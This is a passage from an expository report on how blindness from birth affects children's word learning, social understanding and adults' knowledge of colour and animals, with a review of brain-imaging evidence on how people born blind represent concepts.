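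The delay also grew with age, by about two weeks for each month. This could mean that blind children learn words more slowly for years rather than just starting late, but some of the increase may come from how the researchers measured delay. They note that a child of two and a half can be eighteen months behind, but a one-year-old can't. Their checklist also has norms only up to thirty months, so a four-year-old who says nearly every word on it could still score as behind.

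When the researchers paired each blind child with a sighted child who said the same number of words, the two groups didn't differ reliably in the kinds of words they said, the topics, or how concrete the words were. Most of the words in both groups' vocabularies were ones that sighted adults rate as mainly visual. Many of these words name things that a blind child knows by other means. "Playground", for example, is rated as mainly visual, but a blind child can know a playground from climbing and shouting there.

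Parents might cause the delay by talking differently to a child who can't see. For *Comparing language input in homes of young blind and sighted children*, Campbell, Righter and colleagues recorded 15 blind children aged six to thirty months for most of a day, using small recorders in the children's vests. They matched each blind child with a sighted one by age, sex, number of siblings and mother's education, and transcribed forty minutes for each child. Both groups heard about the same amount of adult speech. Of the speech around the blind children, 55 per cent was addressed to a child, compared with 57 per cent around the sighted children. Strongly visual words such as "moon" and "see" made up about a tenth of the speech in both groups, so the blind children's parents did not avoid talking about what their children couldn't see.

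*Comparing utterance types and contents in the input*, an analysis of recordings from 15 blind and 15 sighted infants, found that the blind children heard slightly more statements, contrary to older reports that parents mostly give blind children orders. The only reliable difference was that the blind children heard more about past, future or hypothetical events (34 per cent of verbs, against 29 per cent for sighted children). This is unlikely to be a disadvantage, since other research links such talk to better language later on. With only 15 pairs, these comparisons can rule out only large differences. They also don't measure whether parents name things while the child is attending to them. When a sighted baby stares at a cup, a parent can say "cup", but the parent of a blind baby often can't tell what has caught the child's attention.

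### Words for what a child can't perceive

A harder test is whether toddlers learn words for things they could perceive only through the sense they lack. In a 2025 study, Campbell and colleagues chose thirty words from the same checklist. Ten were visual (mostly colours, plus "look", "see" and "dark"), ten were about sounds, such as "meow" and "loud", and ten were abstract, such as "tomorrow" and "pretend". They compared 36 blind children with 72 sighted children who had equally large vocabularies. The blind children were about as likely as the sighted children to say the abstract and sound words, but much less likely to say the visual ones.

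The study reports that sighted children were 7.08 times more likely to say the visual words. This figure is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities, and in the statistical model it describes how much wider the gap between blind and sighted children is for visual words than for words about sounds. The effect is large, but it concerns only thirty hand-picked words out of 680, so the two groups' vocabularies can still look alike overall.

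The deaf children's results were less clear. Twenty deaf children with cochlear implants were less likely to say each of the three kinds of words than forty hearing children matched in the same way. The gap was widest for abstract words, and no wider for words about sounds than for visual words. The deaf children had no access to spoken language until they received their implants, at between 8 and 35 months of age, which could have delayed their learning of all three kinds. The study's 108 signing deaf children, both early and late learners, produced visual signs more readily than signs about hearing. This would be expected if children learn words more easily for what they can perceive, but the study had no hearing signers for comparison.

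Parents filled in the checklist, and some may have left "blue" unticked because they assumed a blind child couldn't be saying it. The researchers think parents are at least as likely to notice and remember such a word. They also suggest that the gap may have nothing to do with ability, because a two-year-old with a few hundred words to learn may leave the useless ones until later. Some blind children were saying colour words at sixteen months, and some deaf children were signing "hear" at eighteen months. So perceiving a thing makes its name easier to learn, or more worth learning, but a child can learn the name without perceiving the thing. The checklist records only whether a child says a word, though, and most of the evidence about what toddlers understand by such words still comes from Kelli.

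### Other people

Sight also helps babies follow and direct other people's attention. By about twelve months, sighted babies look where somebody points and have begun to point themselves. This helps establish joint attention, in which two people attend to the same thing and to each other. Blind children tend to reach it later, and later still if they have no sight at all. Campbell, Casillas and Bergelson describe a study in which five blind children in their second year pointed less than sighted children and instead held out an open palm towards things nearby.

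Some of these delays look different when blind and sighted babies are compared on the same task. Blind babies don't reach for a toy that makes a noise until they are about eight to twelve months old, long after sighted babies begin reaching for what they see. But sighted babies don't reach for things by sound alone until about the same age. Blind babies seem to learn to reach by sound at the usual age, but they can't use sight to start reaching earlier.

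Other differences appear once children begin to talk and play. The psychoanalyst Selma Fraiberg, who worked with blind infants in the 1960s and 1970s, described children who said "you" when they meant themselves and who were slow to pretend that a doll was hungry or asleep. Later researchers found that some blind children rarely confuse pronouns. Blind children as a group also tend to pass false-belief tasks later than sighted children, as many deaf children do. Lack of exposure to language can't fully explain this delay, because blind children have heard people talk about thoughts and wishes all their lives. Their performance also depends on the task. In one British version, children felt a warm teapot, discovered that it held sand, and had to say what someone else would expect to find inside. They found this harder than a task like the one with Sally's marble.

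Landau and Gleitman note that before the age of about three, blind children often behave so oddly that people call them autistic. They connect this with the children's confusion about scenes they can't see. The psychologist Peter Hobson took the resemblance to autism more seriously. He thought that sighted babies learn what minds are partly by noticing attitudes directed at a shared world. They can see that their mother is frightened and what frightens her, whereas a blind baby hears the fear but may not know what it is about. In the 1990s, Hobson and his colleagues assessed 24 children aged three to nine who had been blind from birth, and ten met the formal criteria for autism. That is a far higher rate than among sighted children, although all 24 attended special schools, where children with additional difficulties are probably more common.

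Critics object that many signs on the diagnostic lists, such as avoiding eye contact or not following someone's gaze, apply only to a child who can see. They also object that some causes of blindness affect the brain, and that the brain abnormality might produce the autistic features directly. The vocabulary data fit this second objection, but only loosely. The 13 children whose blindness came from the optic nerve or the brain were about twelve months behind, and the 18 whose blindness came from the eye were about four months behind, but with groups this small the difference was not statistically reliable.

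In a follow-up about eight years later, Hobson's team reassessed nine blind children who had met the criteria for autism, together with a group of sighted autistic children. Only one of the nine still met the criteria, while the sighted group still did. The other eight were just as blind as before, so items that presuppose sight can't easily explain why they had met the criteria earlier, unless the assessors had become more lenient. Such an improvement would also be unexpected if lasting brain damage were the cause. The most likely explanation is that these children had lacked one source of information about other people and gradually found other sources. Nine children is a small sample, and the result doesn't mean that no blind child is autistic.

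Mosca, Kritzinger and van der Linde (2015), in *Language and communication development in preschool children with visual impairment*, warn that people attribute blind children's communication difficulties to autism or intellectual disability instead of blindness, and may then leave those difficulties untreated.

### Temperament and character

None of these studies measured personality. Late pronoun use or failure on a false-belief task is some evidence of how a child understands people, but not of whether she is cautious, generous or stubborn, or of how she thinks of herself. To find out whether growing up without sight shapes character, researchers would have to compare people born blind who have no other disability with sighted people of the same age, schooling and family background. They would also need a questionnaire whose items don't assume sight. For example, a question about whether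 someone enjoys exploring unfamiliar places may measure boldness in a sighted teenager, but a blind teenager's answer may depend on the quality of the pavements.

Research on self-concept usually concerns adolescents, and often groups those born blind with those who lost their sight later or can still see a little. Some comparisons find that the blind group thinks less well of itself, and others find no difference. Where there is a difference, overprotective parents or loneliness at school could explain it as well as blindness could. This evidence is too weak to show either that there is a "blind personality" or that growing up without sight leaves character unaffected.

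The way people describe their parents tells us a little about attachment, which this report treats as part of personality. Chauvey and colleagues asked ten French adults born blind, ten who had lost their sight later and ten sighted people to describe their mother and father. The three groups said about the same amount. Those born blind used as many visual words as the sighted, but they mentioned sounds more often than the other two groups. Children who can't see know their parents largely by voice, and this apparently still affects how they describe them as adults. The difference isn't evidence that they love their parents more or less.

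### Several routes to the same ability

Navigation is a particularly clear example of an ability that a child can develop without the usual sense. In *Spatial knowledge in a young blind child*, Landau, Spelke and Gleitman (1984) led a two-year-old who had been blind from birth along certain paths between objects in an unfamiliar layout. She then found her own way between the objects along routes she had never taken. By walking, she had worked out a layout that a sighted child could have seen from the doorway. Her paths weren't perfectly straight, but the researchers attributed this to imprecise control of her movements, not to faulty inferences.

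If blind children develop an ability late, sight is not an enabling condition for it, but one way of acquiring it, and usually the quickest. Kelli used sentences and other people's behaviour to learn what seeing is, and blind infants find toys by sound. The delay still supports the shaping claim, because sight evidently affects when these abilities appear and which words children learn first. The other ways of acquiring these abilities all depend on hearing, touch or the feeling of one's own movements, so they provide no evidence about a child who has none of those.

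Researchers have documented the delay better than the catching up. Blind adults do as well as sighted adults on many language tasks, and process language faster on some of them. But the toddlers in the vocabulary study showed no sign of closing the gap before the age of five, and the adults are different people, who may have been among the faster learners as toddlers. Researchers would need to test the same children repeatedly from infancy to the teenage years to learn when most of them catch up and how many never do. They could also look for effects that remain after blind children's scores match those of sighted children. A child who first joins in pretend games at five has missed two or three years of playing them with other children, which could affect her friendships or confidence even if she later passes every test.

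## What adults born blind know about the visible world

Locke doubted that blind adults understood words for colour. He told of a studious blind man who boasted that he finally understood what "scarlet" meant. When a friend asked what it was, the man said it was like the sound of a trumpet. According to *Aligning sensations*, Locke wanted to show that the word had no meaning for a man who could not see the colour. He accepted that a blind man might learn to call marigolds yellow, but thought the man might take "yellow" to mean the flower's texture.

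In the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021), Marina Bedny of Johns Hopkins University describes a common intuition, going back to Locke, that a blind person could learn the arbitrary fact that tomatoes are red but would still lack any deeper understanding of colour. Psychologists have turned this intuition into a testable prediction that adults born blind will do fairly well when asked what colour something is, but badly when asked which colours are alike or why things have the colours they do.

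### Comparing colours by name

Researchers test whether people know how colours relate by asking them how alike pairs of colours are. Suppose a sighted group and a blind group rate the six possible pairs of four colour names from 1 (completely different) to 7 (the same). The average ratings in this table are invented.

| Pair | Sighted rating | Sighted rank | Blind rating | Blind rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
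| Red and orange | 6.1 | 1 | 5.4 | 1 |
| Green and blue | 4.5 | 2 | 4.9 | 2 |
| Orange and green | 2.8 | 3 | 2.6 | 4 |
| Red and blue | 2.2 | 4 | 3.0 | 3 |
| Red and green | 1.9 | 5 | 2.4 | 5 |
| Orange and blue | 1.5 | 6 | 2.1 | 6 |

A common way to compare the two groups is Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1)

Here d is the difference between a pair's two ranks and n is the number of pairs. ρ is 1 if both groups rank the pairs in the same order, around 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. In the example, only two pairs differ in rank, by one each, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/210, or 0.94.

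A computer can also draw the ratings as a map. It gives each colour a point and moves the points until colours rated as alike are close together and colours rated as different are far apart. With enough colours, sighted people's ratings typically produce a circle that runs from red through orange, yellow, green, blue and purple back to red.

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, cite three studies as evidence that blind adults know that red and orange resemble each other and differ from cool colours like blue and green. Marmor (1978) studied colour names in people who had gone blind at different ages, Shepard and Cooper (1992) included colour-blind people as well as blind ones, and Saysani and colleagues (2018) compared blind people with sighted people. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, adds that blind people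 know that colours form a circle. This structural knowledge is already more than Locke's prediction allows.

Group averages can make blind people look more alike than they are. If half of a group knows that orange is close to red and the other half guesses, the guesses roughly cancel out and the average still puts orange next to red. Individuals differ in what they know about colour. When Connolly and colleagues (2007) asked blind people for the colours of fruits and vegetables, most answered accurately, but *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports that a small subset did not. Even those who knew that bananas are yellow relied less on colour than sighted people did when judging how similar fruits and vegetables are.

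### Ordering and sorting animals

Kim, Elli and Bedny also wanted to know how blind people learn what things look like. They asked about animals, many of which a blind person is unlikely to touch. At a 2016 convention of the National Federation of the Blind in Florida, they tested 20 adults who had been blind from birth. They compared the blind adults with 20 sighted adults of similar age and education, and with 35 other sighted people who did some of the tasks online.

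The participants read animals' names on cards, in Braille or in print. They ordered 13 animals by size and 15 by height, and then sorted 30 animals into piles several times, by shape, skin texture, colour, habitat and diet. In two spoken tasks, they picked which of three animals differed most in shape from the other two, and said whether an animal had skin, scales, feathers or fur.

On average, the blind and sighted groups put the animals in nearly the same order of size. Fifteen of the 20 blind participants and 19 of the 20 sighted ones judged elephants bigger than rhinos. Finer distinctions were harder, and only the sighted consistently ranked bears as larger than cows and giraffes as taller than elephants. A typical blind participant gave half of the animals the same size rank as the online group did, compared with 81 per cent for a typical sighted participant.

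The researchers scored each pair of animals 1 if a participant had put them in the same pile and 0 if not. They averaged these scores within each group and correlated the averages as in the colour example. They also compared each participant's scores with the group averages.

| Sorted by | Blind group with sighted group | Sighted individual with other sighted people | Blind individual with sighted people | Blind individual with other blind people |
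|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

The blind and sighted groups differed most on colour. Sighted people put polar bears, sheep and swans in a white pile, for example, and pigs and flamingos in a pink one. The blind group's results showed no such piles, and blind participants hardly agreed with one another, so they weren't using a shared alternative. On the other features, more than 30 per cent of the blind participants gave answers that the researchers couldn't tell apart from sighted people's, but none did on colour.

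Their mistakes about texture suggest that they inferred an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. Half of the blind participants thought that hippos have fur, and 45 per cent thought that rhinos do. They probably reasoned that these are land mammals and that most land mammals are furry, since it is unlikely that anyone had told them so. Asked which of a wolf, a gorilla and a bear has the most different shape, most sighted people chose the wolf and most blind people chose the gorilla, which belongs to a different branch of the mammals from the other two. Sometimes this kind of reasoning works better than looking. Most of the blind participants correctly said that sharks have scales, which are too fine to see easily, while most of the sighted participants said skin.

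If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should know most about the features that sighted people find easiest to describe. Kim and colleagues asked the participants to label their piles, then calculated for each animal the chance that two words picked at random from the sighted participants' labels would match. This chance averaged 0.47 for colour, 0.17 for texture and 0.11 for shape. So colour was the easiest feature to describe, yet blind and sighted participants agreed least about it. The researchers concluded that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from its kind and habitat. This works well enough for shape and texture but badly for colour, since a polar bear, a swan and a sheep have little in common apart from being white.

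Kim and colleagues admit that they can't fully rule out a different explanation, which goes back to Locke. A blind person has felt round things, so she can learn as much from the word "round" as anyone else, but she has no experience to attach to "white". *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* calls properties like shape and size "remappable", because people usually learn them by sight but can also use another sense. The blind participants may also have known less about animals, since they rated them as less familiar and differed from the sighted even when sorting by diet, which has nothing to do with appearance. But the gap for colour was about twice as large as the gap for diet, so this can't be the whole explanation.

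### Inference or word statistics

In *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan objected that Kim and colleagues had dismissed language too quickly. They used programs that learn about words by predicting which other words occur near them, so words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar representations. The programs have no rule for reasoning from "bird" to "feathers", but they partly reproduced how people had sorted the animals. Like the blind participants, they captured colour much less well than shape. They also recovered much of how animals are related. So blind people may pick up what animals look like from patterns in the words they hear, without having to infer it.

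In *Reply to Lewis et al*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) agreed that language is probably a key source of this knowledge but disagreed about how people learn from it. On every feature, blind and sighted people resembled each other more than either resembled the program. The program also made mistakes that people never make, such as attributing feathers to goldfish. Someone who hears that "florbs" are a kind of bird can conclude that they have feathers and wings without first hearing "florb" in many sentences.

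Another objection was that sighted people's speech is a poor guide to animals' colours. Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, searched 750 million words of film and television subtitles for the same 30 animals. When a colour accompanied an animal's name, it was the animal's typical colour only 25 per cent of the time. For 23 of the animals, the most frequent colour was an untypical one, as in "white elephant". People rarely mention what they assume everyone knows, so a blind person might rely entirely on descriptions and still not learn that elephants are grey.

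The subtitles weaken the argument from ease of description, because people may seldom describe a feature even when it is easy to describe. But they don't explain the furry hippos, and blind people evidently don't just absorb the most frequent combination of words. In *Reply to Ostarek et al* (2019), Kim and colleagues note that when blind participants named the colours of animals, they still gave typical colours more often than untypical ones. The participants presumably understood that the name "Red Lion Hotel" doesn't describe the colour of lions.

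Ostarek and colleagues also called the inference theory circular, because people have to learn what kind of animal something is, probably through language. This objection is weaker than it sounds, since a person can learn from conversation that a hippo is a mammal and then infer something that nobody told her. The remaining disagreement is about how much blind people work out for themselves and how much they pick up directly from patterns of words, which these experiments can't measure precisely. A program that described hippos as furry because it had grouped them with other mammals would be doing something similar to inference.

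### Why things have the colours they have

Sorting by colour mostly tests knowledge of facts, such as whether flamingos are pink, and Locke's prediction says a blind person could learn such facts. To test understanding, Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, asked about the reasons for colours. Their experiments compared 20 adults born blind with 19 sighted adults. Barratt (2021) describes the experiments in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*.

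The participants first named a common colour for each of 54 things. These included natural things, like strawberries, artificial things whose colour serves a purpose, like stop signs, and artificial things whose colour doesn't, like books. Only half of the blind participants said that bananas are yellow, compared with nearly all the sighted ones. The participants then judged how likely two things of the same kind were to have the same colour. Both groups thought this likely for two strawberries or two stop signs, and less likely for two books.

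Answers to a control question suggest that the blind participants were not simply assuming that natural things of one kind are alike in every way. When asked whether two people chosen at random would do the same thing with an object, such as a leaf or a car, both groups reversed the pattern and expected more consistency for artificial things than for natural ones.

They might also have been remembering what they had heard about real strawberries and stop signs, so the researchers invented some objects. Participants imagined an island where people used green gems called "Enly" for power and a yellow device called a "Kanpa" to spray odourless chemicals in the home. Participants then guessed whether the next example of each would be the same colour. Blind and sighted people again made similar judgements.

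The two groups gave broadly similar explanations of why things have their colours. About a third of each said that natural things just are that way, and a similar share mentioned a process, such as photosynthesis in green plants. For things like stop signs, about half of each group mentioned convention and a quarter mentioned visibility. For objects whose colour serves no purpose, both groups often mentioned somebody's taste, though one group did so more than the other (64 per cent against 44).

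An answer could be wrong about the colour and still show some understanding. Indiana Public Media's *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color* (2022) mentions blind participants who said that polar bears are black, and who explained that this helps them absorb heat and stay warm. (The skin under a polar bear's white fur is in fact black, so they may have half remembered something true.)

These results are close to the opposite of the prediction. The blind participants were worse than the sighted at colour facts and about as good at reasoning about them. A sceptic could say that much of this reasoning isn't specific to colour, since knowing that manufacturers can make books however they like would also help someone predict whether two books have the same weight or smell. The answers about visibility are harder to explain this way, because to understand why a stop sign needs a bright colour,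 a person must know that colour affects how easily others can notice something from a distance.

### Verbs of seeing, and things people can hold

Blind adults do better still with verbs of seeing and light. Bedny and colleagues (2019) asked blind and sighted adults how similar such verbs are in meaning. Both groups understood that staring is intense and lasts a long time while peeking is brief, and that a flash is intense while a glow is faint and steady. The two groups' judgements correlated at 0.90, which is high even for two groups of sighted people. Lewis and colleagues found that the programs' word statistics correlated with the blind group's judgements at 0.63 and with the sighted group's at 0.59. Squaring a correlation gives a rough measure of how much two sets of judgements share, which is about 40 per cent for the programs and the blind group and 81 per cent for the blind and sighted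 groups. The word patterns these programs picked up are therefore unlikely to be all that blind and sighted people have in common.

How someone could learn these verbs without sight is easier to explain than how she could learn the colour of a flamingo. "Peek" and "stare" differ largely in how long the act lasts and what the person wants, and a blind person knows about both from her own life. She can also compare a flash to a single loud bang and a glow to a steady hum. These comparisons leave out the light, but they capture most of what the experiment tested.

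Touch also affects what blind people know about objects. Haptic compensation is the idea that touch makes up for some of what sight would contribute. In the study on this idea, people who had gone blind early and matched sighted people rated how strongly they associated words with each of six senses, including touch and the sense of the body's inner state.

*Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* describes a related experiment in which participants acted out words without speaking. Blind participants produced gestures as often as sighted participants for things that people can handle, such as a banana, but less often for animals and for objects too large or distant to handle. They also tended to make a single gesture, such as peeling the banana, where sighted participants might also mime eating it or trace its outline. When listing the features of animals,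 blind participants mentioned fewer perceptible ones than sighted participants did.

The largest differences in this study were again for animals. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reported a similar result when people compared words such as "crow" and "dove". Blind and sighted people differed more about birds and mammals than about places such as swamps and bays, and they agreed least about birds. Blind participants tended to rate different birds as more alike than sighted participants did, as one would expect if they know which animals are birds but know less about how birds differ in appearance. Sighted people who know little about nature also rely heavily on looks, so it would be interesting to see whether blind and sighted birdwatchers agree more.

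### How much groups of twenty can show

A difference between two groups is statistically significant if it is larger than chance would usually produce. With about 20 people in each group, a standard test at the usual threshold would miss a real difference about two times in three if that difference were half as large as the typical spread between individuals. So finding no significant difference is not enough to show that two groups are the same.

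When participants sorted animals by shape, for example, blind individuals had an average correlation of 0.46 with the sighted group, while sighted individuals averaged 0.60, and the difference was not significant (P = 0.13). A rough calculation from the spread that Kim and colleagues report shows that these results fit true differences from about 0.04 in favour of the blind participants to about 0.32 in favour of the sighted ones. The true difference could therefore be zero, or more than half the sighted group's score. The same participants clearly differed on the other test of shape, the odd-one-out task, in which the blind participants agreed with the online group on 55 per cent of questions and the sighted participants on 74 per cent.

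The evidence that blind adults understand colour is stronger than the evidence that they understand it exactly as sighted people do. The claim that they have some understanding rests on positive results, such as sensible judgements about made-up objects, and a small group is enough to establish those. To show that two groups are practically the same, researchers should decide beforehand what difference would be too small to matter, then test enough people to rule out anything larger. A high correlation isn't enough on its own, because the groups can agree about most pairs of words and still differ systematically on a few.

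The samples may also be unrepresentative. The blind participants in the animal study were attending a convention, averaged 30 years old and had more than 15 years of education. They probably know more about the visible world than blind adults who had less schooling or live more isolated lives. A few well-informed blind people are enough to refute Locke, but claims about what blind people usually know require a more representative sample.

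All of these people also live among sighted speakers. Medical Xpress' *Blind people can't see color, but understand it the same way* (2021) reports that the 2021 study's researchers suspect blind people learn about colour casually, through conversation and reading. Those conversations depend on other people being able to see. A community in which nobody had ever seen would have little reason to have a word for red, and might take centuries to discover that surfaces differ in which light they reflect, if it ever did. So these experiments show that a person can understand a good deal about colour without sight, but not that she could if no one had sight. Sighted people depend on others in the same way for much of what they know about bacteria or distant galaxies, which hardly any of them have observed themselves.

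### What red looks like

None of these experiments tests whether a blind person knows what red looks like. Comparing similarity ratings could not test this even in principle, because the ratings record only how colours relate to each other, not how any of them looks. Someone who saw every colour as its opposite on the colour circle would see tomatoes the way others see grass. If the circle were perfectly regular, the distances between colours would be the same for her as for everyone else. She would still rate red as close to orange and far from green, and all her ratings would match other people's.

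Locke's joke about the trumpet falls somewhere between these two kinds of knowledge. People tend to match qualities across the senses. For example, they judge red to be heavier than yellow. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) reports that people who went blind early make the same judgement, but less strongly than sighted people. People might learn such a comparison just from talk about colours, and seeing colours apparently strengthens it. So Locke's blind man may have learned something true about how people think of scarlet, even if he was wrong to boast that he understood the word as they did.

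A well-informed adult who was born blind knows that scarlet is a colour, that it is close to orange and far from green, and why somebody might paint a warning sign with it. Locke was therefore wrong to think that the word "scarlet" would mean nothing to such a person, or only some texture. But this person doesn't know what scarlet looks like, and Locke may still be right that nobody can learn that from words alone. Like Mary before she leaves her black-and-white room, the blind adult has an accurate but incomplete concept of red.

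The missing part could matter in practice if such a person ever gained sight. Suppose he could immediately see coloured patches clearly and judge which were alike. He could arrange them in a circle and compare it with the one he had learned, but if both circles were perfectly regular, he couldn't tell which patch was red. Somebody would have to name one patch for him, and then a neighbouring one, so that he knew which way round the circle to go. Real colours are less regular, and he might know that yellow is usually the lightest, so he could perhaps work out the rest himself.

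## What sight adds: brain imaging and restored sight

A blind person and a sighted person can both say that orange is closer to red than to green, but reach that answer differently. The sighted person might picture the colours, while the blind person might rely on what people say about them. Researchers look for such differences by imaging the brains of blind and sighted people as they think about the same things. Other studies follow people who gain sight after lacking it from birth or infancy.

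### Two codes for colour

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks the oxygen in the blood, which rises in parts of the brain where nerve cells have been active. The simplest measure is how strongly a region responds to one kind of word compared with another. A finer measure, called representational similarity analysis, compares the patterns of activity that different words produce within a region. For example, the pattern for "tomato" might resemble the pattern for "strawberry" more than the pattern for "cucumber". If many other things of similar colour also produce similar patterns, the region probably carries information about colour rather than about how foods are used.

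Wang, Men and colleagues (2020), in *Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain*, looked for brain regions that carry knowledge of object colours in sighted people and in people blind from birth or early childhood. A region in the upper part of the left anterior temporal lobe, near the temple, carried this knowledge in both groups. The visual cortex, at the back of the brain, carried it only in the sighted. Lu, Wang and Bi (2023), in *Object color knowledge representation in the brain of color-blind*, locate the visual cortex region more precisely, in the rear of the fusiform gyrus, a fold on the underside of the brain.

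Yanchao Bi, who took part in both studies, builds a general theory on such results in *Dual coding of knowledge in the human brain* (2021). She proposes that the brain stores knowledge in two codes. One derives from the senses and uses high-level sensory areas. The other derives from language and uses the upper anterior temporal lobe and regions connected with language. A sighted person who knows that roses are red stores this in both codes, while a person born blind stores it only in the language-derived code. So the blind person uses a form of knowledge that the sighted person also has, not a makeshift substitute for it.

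### "Rainbow", "sparkle" and "freedom"

If a blind person knows a rainbow only from descriptions, her brain might treat "rainbow" as an abstract word. Striem-Amit, Wang and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Neural representation of visual concepts in people born blind*, in which 12 people born blind and 14 sighted people listened to Mandarin words in a scanner. An abstract word like "freedom" refers to something that nobody can perceive and that isn't an object. These two features are hard to separate in sighted people, but for blind people, words like "rainbow" refer to objects they can't perceive.

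| Words | Can a person born blind perceive it? | Is there something to perceive? |
|---|---|---|
| "Rain", "beach", "square" | Yes | Yes |
| "Rainbow", "island", "red" | No | Yes |
| "Freedom" | No | No |

The upper part of the left anterior temporal lobe responded more to "rainbow" than to "rain" in blind people, but not in sighted people. A neighbouring area further to the side responded more to "freedom" than to "rainbow". In blind people, an area on the inner side of the lobe, closely linked to regions for perceiving objects, responded more to "rain" than to "rainbow". So blind people's brains process a rainbow partly like an abstract idea and partly like an object.

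"Island" is an odd choice for the second row, since someone on a small island can hear water on every side. However, blind people had rated how well they could perceive each thing, and the result held for all three kinds of word. The groups were small, and the preference for "rain" on the inner side of the lobe was only a non-significant trend in a second experiment with the same people. Three researchers worked on both this study and the one on object colours, so an unconnected team would need to repeat the results before anyone could treat them as settled.

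Alfonso Caramazza told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that blind people learn about red the way everyone else learns about quarks, through words. This describes their learning well, but most people also know red by sight, and nobody knows quarks that way.

The brain scans in *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* covered a wider range of words. Miriam Hauptman and her colleagues (2025) scanned 21 adults born blind and 22 sighted adults, all blindfolded, while they made comparisons between animals, between places, and between verbs for light ("sparkle"), sounds ("squeak") and actions of the hand or mouth. In sighted people, the precuneus, a region deep in the middle of the brain, responds more to words for living things than to words for places. The same difference appeared in the people born blind, which is evidence against the theory that it arises because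 people learn about animals mostly by looking at them.

In both blind and sighted people, a region on the left side of the brain responded more to verbs than to nouns, and it responded as strongly to "sparkle" in the blind group as in the sighted group. To test whether activity there distinguished kinds of verb, the researchers trained a program on the patterns for one set of words and had it classify the patterns for another set. The program did better than chance in both groups, with no reliable difference between them. The patterns for animals and places, however, were easier to tell apart in the sighted group.

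Sight could also matter for understanding other people. If people understood what someone else sees by re-running their own experiences of seeing, a person born blind would have to do it some other way. Bedny, Pascual-Leone and Saxe (2009), in *Growing up blind does not change the neural bases of Theory of Mind*, played stories to blind and sighted adults in a scanner. Some were about people's beliefs, and others were about things like outdated photographs. In both groups, the temporo-parietal junction and several other regions responded more to the stories about beliefs. In a second experiment, a character learned something either by seeing or by hearing it. These regions responded to both kinds of story in blind people much as they did in sighted people.

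This fits what Kelli knew at three about how her mother's sight worked. It also suggests that the delay many blind children show on false-belief tasks has no large effect on these regions in adulthood. But following a story about what someone saw is easier than noticing a glance across a room, and the experiment didn't test how well blind people keep track of others in a group.

### When visual cortex works on language

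The visual cortex remains active in people born blind. When the participants in the study of "sparkle" heard words, activity in the first stages of the visual cortex rose above its resting level in the blind group. In the sighted group it stayed at or below that level, perhaps because the brain suppresses visual activity during listening. *Similar object shape representation encoded in the inferolateral occipitotemporal cortex* describes one explanation, the pluripotent hypothesis. On this view, visual cortex that receives no visual signals from birth can take on quite different work, such as language or mathematics, and its connections with the brain's higher-level systems often grow stronger.

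The visual cortex could be active during listening without helping anyone understand, so disrupting it is a better test. An earlier version of *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* describes an experiment by Amedi and colleagues (2004), who applied magnetic pulses to the back of the head to briefly disrupt the cortex underneath. People born blind then had more trouble producing a verb to go with a noun, and most of their errors were in meaning. Ostarek and Bottini mention evidence that blind people understand complicated sentences better than sighted people do. Using the visual cortex for language may help them, or they may have had more practice relying on words alone.

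It is less clear how much the visual cortex has changed. Oosterhof, Collignon and colleagues found that part of it distinguishes eight categories of sound in both sighted people and people who went blind early, though more reliably in the blind. Blindness may therefore strengthen connections that everyone has, rather than give the tissue a new function. *Semantic representations in the visual cortex of blind and sighted humans* argues for a similar view. Its reviewers objected that it lacked some control analyses and might not have tested the main predictions of the pluripotent hypothesis. On either view, it is still unclear what the visual cortex contributes to meaning. In Hauptman's study, activity there barely distinguished one category of word from another, even in blind people.

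If the result with magnetic pulses is right, the visual cortex of people born blind passes the test of mutual manipulability for at least one language task. Giving them words changes its activity, and disrupting it changes how well they do. It would then be a working part of their thinking, though it has never taken part in seeing. This is a problem for anyone who argues that thinking is partly perceptual because it uses perceptual areas of the brain. What a piece of cortex does depends on its connections and not only on where it is, so a defender of weak embodiment must show that an area does the same work in thinking as it does in perceiving. (Donaldson, measuring Bridgman's cortex, had expected a lost sense to leave only stunted tissue.)

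### Whether an active region is part of a concept

When sighted people answer questions such as whether a school bus is closer in colour to an egg yolk or to butter, brain regions that respond to seen colours also become active. An empiricist would say that this activity is part of knowing the bus's colour. But a person might understand the question by other means and then picture the bus to make a fine comparison, or the activity might be a by-product that contributes nothing. fMRI has trouble separating these possibilities because blood flow takes several seconds to respond, by which time understanding and picturing may both be over. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* repeats a common complaint that much of the evidence for re-run perception is correlational.

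Some theories also fall between the empiricist's view and its opposite. Ostarek and Bottini describe a "grounding by interaction" model, in which concepts are amodal but exchange information with sensory systems. Losing a sense could then impoverish a concept without destroying it. Hauptman and colleagues discuss an older theory in which a concept has an abstract core that everyone shares and, for people with the right sense, a procedure for recognising examples. Blind and sighted people would then share the core of "ripe tomato", but only sighted people could find one by looking.

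This second theory fits the results on object colours, but it fits less well with those on animals and sparkling. People also recognise these by sight, yet sighted people's visual areas showed no extra response to them. Hauptman and colleagues suggest that someone can recognise a flashing light without a stored memory of how flashing looks, but has to remember the colour of a rose. They call this explanation speculative, and it does not account for the result on animals.

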